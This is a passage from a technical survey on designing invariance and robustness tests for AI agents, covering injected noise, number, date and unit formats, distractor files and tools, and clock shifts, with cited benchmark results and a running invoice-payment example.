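All seven agents did worse with noise, losing between 13.8 and 78.6 percent of their original successes. AppAgent lost the largest share, falling from 14 completed tasks to 3. Allowing three attempts per task may hide some of the damage to strong agents. If noise cut an agent's chance of success per attempt from 100 to 50 percent, the agent would still pass 87.5 percent of tasks within three attempts.

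The kind of noise made a large difference. Agents lost 35.3 percent of their successes to delays, interruptions and loading failures, 26.7 percent to misleading or ambiguous content, 23.1 percent to controls that behaved unexpectedly, and 16.0 percent to changes in appearance. The changes in appearance included smaller text and tighter line spacing, which leave the words on the page, as well as cookie banners and embedded windows, which cover them. Blurring and greying the page had almost no effect, while one type of embedded window caused one of the largest losses. The results for individual types of noise are rough, because 207 tasks across 42 types is only about five tasks per type.

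Some of the noise changes much more than presentation. In one type, a page fails to load and its "retry" button leads back to the same error. Wu and colleagues had people complete a sample of the noisy tasks within ten steps, which is good evidence that those tasks were still possible but doesn't show that they were equally easy. An extra step to close a window or scroll sideways uses a tenth of the agent's step limit.

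The agents' routes changed even when the outcome did not. Wu and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean run into the noisy one and divided by the length of the clean run. The average was 0.81 where both runs succeeded. Two clean runs would also differ, so noise doesn't account for all of the difference.

### When a change is neutral

Several of these changes are invariance relations only under conditions that the tester can check before running an agent.

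| Change | Invariance relation if | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a file or record | Every reference changes too, and the lost clue is just as easy to find elsewhere | The task becomes longer, or impossible |
| Rename a tool's parameter | A description states what the parameter accepts | The agent has to guess, and refusing to guess may be reasonable |
| Rename identifiers in code | Names that outside software relies on stay fixed | The program breaks |
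| Relabel a person, product or account | The instruction changes too, and the new label is valid and equally informative | A different final state may become correct |
| Reorder a list or menu | The same items stay visible, and the instruction doesn't refer to position | The agent needs extra steps, or "the first invoice" means another one |
| Cover, delay or remove an element | The agent doesn't need that element | The usual route no longer works |

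Whether a failure caused by a meaningless or misleading name counts as a defect remains open to dispute, and an experiment on code could separate their effects. The tester would rename the file that needs fixing in three ways, using a synonym, a random string and a name that suggests another purpose. Each time, the tester would update every import and add no decoys or forwarding files. If the agents' success rate fell sharply with the misleading name but not at all with the other two, they would be treating names as evidence, much as a programmer does. A drop with the synonym would be a clear defect. A drop with the random string would need a further test in which a comment at the top of the file describes its purpose. If the comment restored the agents' success, the random string had removed useful information.

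To test the effect of order, the tester could run each Northwind task with the ten invoices in their original order, with them shuffled, and with INV-17 moved to the second page. If the agent performed worse on the shuffled version by more than the usual variation between runs, that would count against it, since every invoice is still on the screen.

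## Changes of locale, unit and format

If an accounting system switches from English to German number formatting, the Northwind invoice for €1,250.40 appears as €1.250,40. The company owes the same amount, so on the invariance view the agent should pay it just as reliably. A critic can reply that the agent now has to work out what the dot and the comma mean, so this is a harder reading task rather than the same input in another form.

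The effect of changing a locale, unit or format depends on how much work the change adds. To read a new separator, an agent only needs to know the convention, but to report in miles a distance shown in kilometres, it must also do a calculation. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) compared English maths problems in imperial units with metric versions and found no evidence that the units mattered. Changing the units throughout a problem leaves nothing to convert. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) asked in Korean for financial figures in won instead of US dollars, and accuracy fell by 38 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 36 for Aya 32B and 27 for Qwen2.5 72B. To answer in won, the models had to recall the dollar figure and the exchange rate, then multiply.

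### Converting every value, and converting back

In a format relation, g converts every affected value from one convention to another, and the verifier converts the values in the final state back before comparing. The affected values include those in the instruction, the tool schema and any limits or examples. If the tester converts the invoice amounts to German format but leaves an approval limit as the English "1,000", an agent that applies the German rule will read the limit as one euro.

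A tester can avoid such mismatches by reducing each value to a neutral form and generating every version from it. For dates, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts the year, month and day, then writes them in several styles and five languages.

Translating fields one at a time can break the references between them. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BabelArena*, adapted 40 agent tasks into Chinese this way, and eight had broken references, such as a product named differently in the request and the database. When they reused one translation for each name and added checks by models and people, only one task had this fault. Such faults can look like weaknesses in the agent. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, adapted GAIA into five languages and found that careful adaptation raised agents' success by up to 32.7 percent over lightly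 edited machine translations.

Another option is to leave the stored values alone and convert them on their way to and from the agent. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) puts a wrapper around the tools of τ²-bench that converts the agent's localised arguments to the original English values and localises the tools' responses. This keeps scoring simple but hides an error, because an agent that sends a Thai value succeeds even though a real tool that accepts only English values would reject the call.

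### 1,250.40 written as 1.250,40

The amount "1.250,40" has only one sensible reading because it contains both separators, but "1.250" could mean 1,250 or one and a quarter. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) gives a similar example, 123.456, where the wrong convention changes the value by a factor of a thousand. For the task to have one correct answer, the environment has to state the convention or show other amounts that make it clear, and the tool schema has to specify how to write the payment amount. Because reformatting loses no information, the verifier can convert both amounts to whole cents and require them to be exactly equal.

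Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues isolated the effect of separators in *1,729 vs. १७२९* (2026). They gave nine models 336 sums in six number formats, with no tools and an instruction to reply with only the answer. Accuracy was highest with English separators and lowest with German ones. In a statistical model of the results, German separators cut the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth of the odds with English separators.

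Part of the difficulty was in formatting the answer. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, most of the large models did fairly well, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the main exception. Requiring the answer in the same format as the question roughly halved the odds of success. Naming the separators in the prompt recovered nearly all of that loss, and two worked examples raised the odds to about five times what they were when any format was accepted. Kaye also found that stating the rules in the prompt helped five small models localise numbers, dates and times.

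These were calculations without an environment, and an agent with a calculator would avoid much of the arithmetic. Rabanser and colleagues changed number, date and time formats in full agent tasks, but they changed other features at the same time, so their results don't isolate the effect of format.

### 03/04/2026 read as March or April

The date 03/04/2026 can mean 3 April or 4 March, depending on whether the day or the month comes first. In the Northwind task, this ambiguity can change the payment. In day-first format, INV-17 is dated 01/03/2026 (1 March) and INV-09 is dated 03/02/2026 (3 February). An agent that reads them month first sees 3 January and 2 March, concludes that INV-09 is newer and pays €980.00.

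If nothing in the environment shows whether the day or month comes first, that is a defensible guess, and the test is at fault. A column heading of "DD/MM/YYYY" would leave only one correct answer, as would a locale setting the agent can read or another supplier's invoice dated 28/02/2026, which can only be day first. Without such a clue, it is sensible for the agent to ask the user, but a verifier that checks for a payment will fail it.

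The verifier should allow no tolerance here either. The two readings of 03/04/2026 are 30 days apart, and a window wide enough to cover both would accept almost any payment date. *Date Fragments* (2025) instead accepts every valid interpretation of an ambiguous date. That rule is fair for a question about dates, but in the Northwind task it would accept a payment of either invoice.

Converting a time to another time zone can change its date. At 23:30 UTC on 1 March, it is 2 March in Paris. When clocks go back in autumn, one hour of local time occurs twice, so the verifier can't convert a time in that hour back to UTC unless the record includes the offset.

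Models without tools often get the time-zone offset wrong. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) examined 200 wrong answers by Llama3-70B and attributed 48.2 percent to a wrong offset, 25.3 percent to daylight saving and 22.3 percent to miscalculating the difference. In an example from *TCP* (2025), a scheduling benchmark, a model took Central European Time to be two hours ahead of UTC instead of one and gave a project finish time that was an hour too early. An agent that can run code could look up the offset, so these error rates may not apply to it.

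### Miles converted to kilometres

Suppose an expenses system records a trip of 120 miles. The tester displays it as 193 km, rounded from 193.12, but the claim form still asks for miles. Dividing 193 by 1.609344 gives 119.92, so a verifier that accepts only 120 would fail an agent that converted correctly.

Rounding to whole kilometres can shift a distance by up to half a kilometre, or 0.31 miles. If the form takes one decimal place, the agent's own rounding can add 0.05. In general, the tolerance must be at least

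r/(2k) + q/2,

where r is the rounding step in the new unit, k is the number of new units in one old unit, and q is the step to which the agent rounds its answer. It must also be too small to admit a wrong answer. Here a tolerance of 0.4 miles is enough. It rejects an agent that divides by 1.6 and enters 120.6, so a tester who considers that shortcut acceptable needs a wider one.

Rounding can also erase a difference that the task depends on. Converting whole miles to whole kilometres always keeps different distances distinct, but 88 km and 89 km both round to 55 miles. Suppose the company reimburses trips of up to 100 miles and an employee claims for 100.3. In whole kilometres, both the limit and the trip become 161, so a claim that the agent should refuse looks valid. Before running the agent, the tester should check that every comparison and ranking comes out the same after conversion,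 and keep more decimal places if one doesn't.

Every number also needs a unit, because the country alone may not determine the unit. The answer key in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) lists miles per hour for speed but Celsius for temperature in the United Kingdom.

When a test changes the currency, the environment has to supply a fixed exchange rate, or the correct answer will change from day to day. *ReflectPO* (2026) includes an example in which an agent has to set a budget limit of 20,000 yuan with a tool that takes US dollars. The correct value is $2,857.14, which implies seven yuan to the dollar. The agent corrected the limit after using a conversion tool. With the rate and the rounding rule fixed, the verifier can require an answer that is exact to the cent.

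### The same document as text, Markdown, JSON or CSV

The same records can also arrive in a different type of file. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested this with 1,000 cases: 250 each of medical exam questions, patient records, decisions about people and credit card accounts. They uploaded each case as plain text, Markdown, JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (a table with values separated by commas), with three runs per format on each of four commercial document services. That made 48,000 runs, which they checked against three relations:

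- The decision should be the same in every format.
- The evidence cited for it should overlap by at least 30 percent, measured by category, such as age or symptom.
- If three repeated runs agree in one format, they should also agree in the others.

The table shows the percentage of cases that violated each relation, averaged over the four datasets.

| Service and model | Decision | Evidence | Stability |
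|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 41.3 | 28.9 | 67.9 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 46.2 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.7 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 49.5 | 24.8 | 50.2 |
| Average | 41.3 | 25.1 | 45.3 |

CSV files lowered accuracy the most. On patient records, average accuracy was 93.1 percent with plain text and 67.9 percent with CSV. Qwen-Long lost 56 points on these records, and GPT-4o lost 52 points on the exam questions. In one case, GPT-4o correctly gave two patients equal priority when it read a text file, but favoured one of them when it read the CSV version, citing their jobs instead of their symptoms. In 36 percent of the evidence violations, the model cited different evidence but made the same decision.

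The violation rates for decisions are hard to interpret on their own because a service that changes its answer between identical runs will violate the first relation even if the format has no effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often decisions differed between two runs in the same format. The accuracy losses are better evidence that format matters. Format also affected how consistent repeated runs were. On patient records, GPT-4o's three runs agreed in only 14 percent of cases with CSV, compared with over 95 percent with each of the other formats.

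Converting every file to the format that worked best for each service reduced decision violations by 44.2 points on two of the datasets, while a majority vote over three runs reduced them by 7.1. The first reduction is almost automatic because conversion turns the four versions of each case into the same file. GPT-4o's accuracy on patient records is a more useful measure, and it was 69.9 percent with CSV and 98.7 percent with Markdown.

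The fault may lie in the text-extraction software rather than the models, since the experiment tested each service as a whole. The services only answered questions about a file. An agent with a task checked by a verifier could reopen the file or parse it with code, so its losses might be smaller.

### Websites and tools in other languages

Tests of full agent tasks mostly change language, numerals and currency together. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) uses six websites that run on the same code in English and four other languages. Three of the sites convert prices to local currency at a fixed rate, and the correct answers change to match. The verifier standardises numerals in the agent's answers and checks the final database on tasks that alter it. The table shows the success rate on 450 text-based tasks in English and the change in percentage points in the other languages.

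| Model | English (%) | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |

Unfamiliar numerals are probably not the main cause of these losses, because the Amharic sites keep Western numerals and three of the four models still lost the most in Amharic. The closed models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

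SEATauBench separates the layers more carefully, using five Asian languages and three models: GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Average pass@1 was 0.62 in English, 0.61 when only the conversation changed language, 0.55 when only the tool schemas did, and 0.51 when everything did. The tool-schema figure covers only two models, so it isn't fully comparable. With everything localised, GPT-5-mini made 0.91 argument errors per 100 turns, while it missed more than six actions and breached guidelines more than six times. But the wrapper accepts localised arguments, which removes one source of argument errors.

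Mixing languages hurts agents' performance in some cases but not others. *J-tau* (2026) found that capable models did about as well on Japanese telephone-service tasks when the tools remained in English. It also describes failures by GLM-5.2 in another benchmark, where the tools accepted values in a different language from the conversation. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) found that changing the language to Chinese, with the same tasks and interfaces, affected some agents more than others, but a tablet layout caused larger drops for all of them.

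Changing the character encoding stores the same text as different bytes. This is an invariance relation only if the new encoding can represent every character and the agent's tools can read it. Latin-1, an older Western European encoding, has no euro sign, so converting the Northwind invoices to it would lose the currency. Software may also add invisible characters to keep dates in order within right-to-left text. An agent that copies them can fail an exact match, so Monjur and colleagues remove them from answers before checking. There is almost no evidence on how often encoding makes agents fail. AGNI's re-encoded log files, which made GPT-5.5's searches fail, are a single example, and they were a path-changing test.

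### Failure to read, convert or write a value

An agent that pays Northwind €1.25 instead of €1,250.40 may have misread "1.250,40" and sent the payment tool 1.25, or it may have understood the amount but sent the text "1.250,40" to a tool that ignores commas. Both mistakes produce the same final state, so the tester has to look at the tool call to distinguish them. An agent can also read a value correctly but convert it wrongly, for example by multiplying 193 km by 1.609 instead of dividing and reporting 310.5 miles.

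*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes a calendar task in which an agent's parser found the meetings but not their times, because it didn't allow for the letter "T" between date and time. The agent repaired the parser and passed all three tests. If a harness lets an agent inspect its own output, the agent can therefore correct a reading error and still complete the task, though with a delay.

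**Converting.** *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests whose values didn't match the tool's format, such as pounds for a tool that takes kilograms. Accuracy was significantly lower than on requests that needed no conversion. Some items also required outside knowledge, such as the coordinates of the town of Kumbo, so an error on those items doesn't show that a model can't convert units.

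Agents can fail when passing a value to a tool. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly converted 88 km to 54.6806 miles, then repeatedly failed to save the result because it passed a code expression instead of a plain value. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes a more common version of this failure, in which a model picks the right tool but copies a value in the user's language when the tool expects English.

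A model can also read a number correctly and still fail to calculate with it. Reddy and colleagues found that four large models converted numerals from 20 other scripts into ordinary digits with average accuracies of 77 to 92 percent. But when the models had to calculate and answer in those scripts, performance fell by an average of 66 to 87 percent. Better instructions may fix only the format of the answer. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of time and calendar problems, restating the required output format improved formatting but didn't consistently improve reasoning.

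None of these experiments changes only the separators, the date order or the units in a full agent task and then checks the final state. The number-format results come from isolated sums, and the website results combine several changes. A tester could fill part of this gap by running the Northwind task with the invoice amounts in English or German format and a payment tool that expects one format or the other, giving four combinations. When the formats match, the agent can copy the amount, so those runs serve as controls. Failures with an English-format page and a German-format tool would suggest that the agent has trouble writing German-format amounts. If the agent failed only with a German-format page and an English-format tool, it would probably be misreading the page.

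## Irrelevant files, records, tabs and notifications

Unlike a format change, adding material gives the agent more to look through, though the original records stay the same. If forty new files appear in the Northwind folder and the agent starts paying the wrong invoice, that is a defect under the invariance view. A critic can reply that some of the new files may have been relevant, or that the agent only had more to search.

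### What counts as a distractor

A distractor relation adds material D to the initial state and expects the agent to make the same changes as before. The map h adds D to each correct final state, so the agent also has to leave D as it found it. The relation holds if:

- nothing in D satisfies the task's selection rule, which here is "the most recent unpaid Northwind invoice";
- D doesn't alter anything the task needs;
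- D contains no instructions.

The unpaid €310.00 invoice from the supplier Eastgate meets all three conditions, but a newer unpaid Northwind invoice breaks the first. Whether a record is irrelevant also depends on the instruction. If the instruction were "pay every unpaid invoice under €500", the agent would have to pay the Eastgate invoice.

Damage to a resource the agent needs is easier to miss. Suppose the tester adds a scheduled payment to Eastgate that leaves only €1,000 in the company's account. The payment has nothing to do with Northwind, but the agent can no longer pay INV-17.

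Some benchmarks automatically check whether distractors are accidentally relevant. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) discards a candidate distractor tool if the agent could run it in the current state and complete the task with it. *MINTEval* (2026), a memory benchmark, inserts sentences between the facts an agent must remember and removes any inserted sentence that could alter the answer.

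The rule against instructions covers harmless ones as well as attacks, because both test something other than distraction. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI worked on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. They followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent). Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and still mostly did what the file said. Following the file may be the wrong choice, but it isn't distraction, since instruction files are meant to be followed.

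### Unrelated, same type and near duplicate

Distractors can be more or less like the target. The table orders some additions to the Northwind accounts by closeness.

| Closeness | Addition | Why it is not the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A canteen menu in the shared folder | It isn't an invoice |
| Same type | An unpaid Eastgate invoice dated 20 January | Wrong supplier |
| Near duplicate | An unpaid Northwind invoice dated 12 January | Not the most recent |
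| Near duplicate | A paid Northwind invoice dated 5 March | Already paid |

The near duplicates are the most informative because each fails only one part of the selection rule. An agent that never checks payment status will try to pay the invoice dated 5 March. Adding that invoice leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the tester can reuse the original verifier. Marking INV-17 as paid exposes the same fault but changes the correct answer. An exact unpaid copy of INV-17 under another number would be too similar, because the agent would have two equally good candidates.

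Experiments only partly support the expectation that distractors cause more errors as they become more similar to the target. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) asked models to find one record among 300. Unrelated records caused no errors, and neither did records on the same subject that gave a different kind of information. When the other records had the same format as the target but described different entities, accuracy fell to 88.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 96.7 percent for GPT-4.1. When those entities also shared a surname with the target, accuracy was 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 98.3 percent for GPT-4.1. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was statistically significant.

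*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested three levels of distractor similarity. Near-identical and same-type distractors were about equally hard, while a mixture of types was 18 to 47 points easier. Unrelated material can do more harm than similar material if the agent relies on a search tool. In *MINTEval*, sentences from novels hurt a retrieval-based system more than sentences written like the facts, because the system retrieved the sentences from novels more often.

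### Separating distraction from length

Every addition also makes the input longer, and length alone hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded inputs with blank space, which contains almost nothing distracting, and the performance of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B still fell, even when the evidence was placed right before the question.

A tester therefore needs a control condition with the same amount of added text but no competing items. Suppose the changed environment has 50 added invoices. The control would have 50 added records of the same length from an unrelated part of the business, such as room bookings, displayed in the same list. Writing T for the original task, T_f for the version with filler and T_d for the version with distractors, the total loss splits into two parts:

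p(T) − p(T_d) = [p(T) − p(T_f)] + [p(T_f) − p(T_d)].

If the agent succeeds in 90 percent of original runs, 84 percent with room bookings and 60 percent with invoices, then 6 points of the loss come from length and 24 from the invoices' resemblance to the target. To vary the number of distractors, the tester replaces some filler with invoices and keeps the total at 50. In each condition, INV-17 should appear equally often near the start, middle and end of the list, with distractors on both sides. Ghaffari and colleagues balanced the target's position in this way and padded their records to a fixed length.

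*MUDDLE* (2026) compared documents on the same topic as the source with random documents of the same length. For gpt-5-mini, the same-topic documents lowered accuracy slightly more than the random ones, which had little effect.

Ghaffari and colleagues also offer a reason why the number of distractors should matter. In their simplified model of attention, the target has a limited score, and one distractor with a high enough score is sufficient to crowd it out. With N independent distractors, accuracy can be at most

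a₀ + (1 − a₀)qᴺ,

where q is the chance that a single distractor stays below the threshold and a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can have when the target gets too little attention. N counts only distractors that compete with the target, so a thousand canteen menus might count for less than five Northwind invoices.

In a small test of this formula, GPT-4o had to find a fact in a passage from a novel, among several decoys with the same wording. It succeeded in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. The formula predicts a steady decline, and accuracy instead dropped once and then stayed level. But every wrong answer was one of the decoys, so the model was confusing similar facts.

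Research on distractors began in 2023 with irrelevant sentences in school arithmetic problems. The effect of adding more distractors varies between models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), a successor to that research, reports that going from 1 to 50 distractors lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics from 96.5 to 80.0 percent, but Qwen3-14B's only from 92.5 to 91.0 percent.

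Context length is harder to control for with agents because they choose what to read. Two folders of equal size can produce contexts of very different lengths if one contains many files that look worth opening. The tester shouldn't equalise the context lengths, since the extra reading is an effect of the distractors. It is better to run the test at the usual step limit and again at a generous one. If the success rate recovers with more steps, the agent needed a longer search. If the agent still pays the wrong invoice, it is failing to focus on the relevant files.

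### Extra files and records

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of workspace clutter in *DuMateBench*, a benchmark of 200 office and coding tasks reconstructed from real user sessions. They added backups, old versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content to the workspaces at three levels of intensity. At the highest level, they based the additions on up to ten of the files in each workspace. They tested five harnesses, all running Claude Opus 4.8.

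| Harness | Score, ordinary workspace | Score lost at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 1.7 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 20.1 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 10.5 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 9.5 |

The model was the same throughout, so susceptibility to clutter can't depend on the model alone. DuMate was also the slowest harness in ordinary workspaces, at 1,039 seconds per task compared with 464 for Claude Code, so it may check more before it acts. But the tasks came from DuMate's users, which could favour it. A language model's judgement of output quality makes up 70 percent of each score, so the scores are not success rates.

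Niu and colleagues left the necessary files unchanged, but some of their additions may do more than distract the agent, because a second file with conflicting values can make the task ambiguous. If the folder holds two versions of an invoice, one for €1,250.40 and one for €1,520.40, and nothing shows which is current, the agent can't know which amount to pay. The study also had no length-matched control, so the losses may partly reflect longer searches.

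The clearest effect of adding irrelevant database records is that agents search more. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act, for instance by confirming that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. In one experiment, they withheld a decisive record, gave the agent the other relevant records, and then added irrelevant ones. With the irrelevant records added, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash made an average of 1.0 to 1.2 more look-ups per run. The models showed no clear change in how often they went ahead with the action, but with about 43 cases per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

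Near-duplicate records can cause an agent to fail before the model sees them. *StaleBench* (2026) stored an old and a current version of the same fact in an agent's memory. A similarity search returned the old version 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance, because both versions matched the question equally well. A model that received both records with their dates might have easily picked the current one. In that case, the fault lies in the harness's search tool, and replacing the model wouldn't fix it.

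Working in several steps may also magnify the effect of noise. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), turning a reasoning model into an agent improved its results on clean inputs, but when distractors were present, the agent did worse than the model alone. The paper suggests this happens because a wrong partial conclusion carries over into later steps and leads to more irrelevant searches.

### Open windows, pop-ups and notifications

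A moving background, like those in Stone and colleagues' control tasks, mainly distracts the agent. A pop-up can also cover a button, and a dialog may block everything else until the agent closes it, which makes the relation path-changing. A notification that appears in a corner and then disappears is purely a distractor.

The dialogs in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) include permission requests, such as one for camera access. On a real phone, pressing "Allow" would change a setting that isn't part of the task. A verifier that requires every field outside the task to stay unchanged would then fail the run, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether it should.

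*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added common disturbances to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Clean | Pop-ups | Overlapping application windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2 | 10.3 | 19.3 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4 | 15.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
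| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

Closing a pop-up uses a step, and the runs were short, so part of the loss could come from the step limit. But Sun and colleagues also describe failures of focus: some agents clicked on pop-ups when the button they needed was fully visible, and others carried out the right operation in the wrong window. All of these models are old by late 2026, and most could do few of the tasks even on a clean desktop.

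*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes more care to keep the additions harmless. Its version of OSWorld simulates a second person using the same computer, with notifications, dialogs and activity in other applications. The simulated person types and clicks only in windows they opened, never touches files that the verifier checks, and never causes a disruption that takes more than a few actions to undo. Each task has one interruption, which occurs at the same moment for every model.

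UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 68 of 300 tasks without interruptions and 61 with them, a loss of about a tenth. Sun and colleagues' pop-ups cut the same model's successes by more than half. Scoring accounts for some of this difference, because Zhou and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Training with interruptions helped little. A model trained on successful runs without interruptions solved 28.3 percent of the interrupted tasks, and one whose training included interruptions solved 29.0 percent, a difference of two tasks.

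Extra windows do little harm when the agent only has to find the right place to click. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), the best models were about as accurate with many windows open as with few, and similar-looking windows behind the target made little difference. Performance fell further when distractors were combined with windows that partly covered the target. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents cope better with distractions if they receive the accessibility tree (a structured text description of the screen) as well as a screenshot. These experiments used desktop windows and phone dialogs, so it is still unclear how much extra browser tabs alone affect an agent.

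### Growing tool catalogues

Companies also keep adding tools to their agents. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites an earlier test with 49 to 741 tools in which performance dropped by 7 to 85 percent. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7 percent with 15 tools to 50.8 percent when synthetic distractors brought the total to 120. Cutting the list to 43 tools chosen for the workload raised accuracy to 59.8 percent. A shorter list also means a shorter prompt, so these results don't separate the effect of distraction from that of prompt length.

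Adding irrelevant items doesn't always hurt performance. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) gave a coordinating agent ten irrelevant helper agents to choose from. GPT-4.1's task completion fell from 52 to 48 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 46 to 48 percent. With only 99 scenarios, both changes could be due to chance.

The largest recent test is Qiao, Pan and colleagues' *Δτ-Bench* (October 2026). It has 1,588 tasks in 42 areas of work, such as farming and medical engineering. The tasks share a catalogue that changes over six versions and contains 799 to 892 tools, and the agent has to search it for the tools it needs. GPT-5.5 running in Codex found 90 percent of the tools on the reference path, but only 20 percent of the tools it gathered were on that path. It completed 42 percent of the tasks, the best result of any configuration.

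Qiao and colleagues then removed irrelevant tools in stages, using DeepSeek-V3.2. Success rose when the search covered only the right area of work, rose again when the agent received only tools related to the task, and was highest when it received only the relevant tools from the current version. Adding the correct sequence of tools made no further difference. The agent could evidently plan the work but had trouble finding the right tools.

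The catalogue deliberately contains several tools that do the same job, so this isn't purely a distractor test. Choosing a tool that could complete the task still counts as a mistake in the 20 percent figure if the tool isn't on the reference path. The verifier also accepts extra database changes as long as all the correct ones are present, so an agent could pass even if an irrelevant tool led it to take an unnecessary action. A verifier that required the other fields to stay unchanged would probably find more harm.

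Poor tool descriptions cause some of the performance loss when tools are added. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) added up to 150 tools to each task and found that rewritten descriptions reduced the resulting drop in performance by 29 percent. If two tools have nearly the same description, choosing the wrong one may be due more to the catalogue than to the agent.

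### When noticing new material is useful

An agent could do well on every distractor test by ignoring anything unfamiliar, but this would make it a worse agent. In *Δτ-Bench*, some new tools can each replace several old ones, so an agent that keeps to its familiar tools may still succeed but takes more steps than necessary. Engländer and colleagues' agents showed a similar weakness when they came across complete solutions but did not use them.

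For this reason, a distractor test should check the final state. An agent that opens the Eastgate invoice, sees that it's from the wrong supplier and then pays INV-17 should pass. The tester can report the extra look-ups separately, because they take time and money.

An agent often can't tell whether something is relevant until it has looked. Suppose a notification appears during the Northwind task. The agent should still pay INV-17 if the notification is about a change to Eastgate's opening hours, but it should pay INV-09 if the notification is that Northwind has cancelled INV-17. An agent that dismisses every notification unread passes in the first case and fails in the second, so a tester who runs only the first case would reward the agent for ignoring notifications.

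## Shifted dates and clocks

Changing a date can be irrelevant to a task or important to it, depending on which dates the tester moves and what the correct outcome depends on.

Suppose the clock in the Northwind task reads 10 March 2026, and Northwind takes 2 percent off INV-17 if the company pays by 15 March. The correct payment is then €1,225.39 instead of €1,250.40.

| What moves | Clock | INV-17 dated | Discount ends | Correct payment |
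|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 March | 1 March | 15 March | €1,225.39 on 10 March |
| Everything, by 28 days | 7 April | 29 March | 12 April | €1,225.39 on 7 April |
| Only the clock, by 3 days | 13 March | 1 March | 15 March | €1,225.39 on 13 March |
| Only the clock, by 28 days | 7 April | 1 March | 15 March | €1,250.40 on 7 April |

**An irrelevant date.** If the outcome doesn't depend on the date, shifting the date shouldn't change it. A maths question, for example, has the same answer on any day. In the Northwind task without the discount, the right invoice depends on the order of the two invoice dates and not on today's date, so only the payment date should change.

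**A joint shift.** If the clock, the records and the instruction all move by k days, the correct final state moves by k days too. Writing σₖ for the map that adds k days to every date,

C(σₖ(T)) = σₖ(C(T)).

This is an invariance relation, and the verifier checks it by undoing the shift.

If only the clock moves, from c to c + k, a discount deadline D may pass. The correct payment changes when c ≤ D < c + k. The relation is then output-changing, and it catches an agent that takes the discount without checking the date.

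Airline tasks in τ²-bench contain a similar rule. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents in skills they lack, describes a customer who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket booked 14 days ago without insurance. The policy forbids it, but the booking system would accept the cancellation, so the agent has to check eligibility itself. If the clock were set back 13½ days, the ticket would be 12 hours old and the customer could cancel, because the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking.

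Moving a clock backwards can create contradictions. If the clock is set back to 20 February, an invoice dated 1 March shouldn't exist yet, and an agent that stops to ask about it is behaving sensibly.

### 364 days or 365

A joint shift keeps the number of days between any two dates, but it can change calendar properties such as the weekday. A shift of 364 days is exactly 52 weeks, so every date keeps its weekday, while a shift of 365 days moves every date forward by one weekday. Even a shift by a whole number of weeks can break rules that depend on other calendar properties.

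| Rule that depends on | Original | After the shift | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
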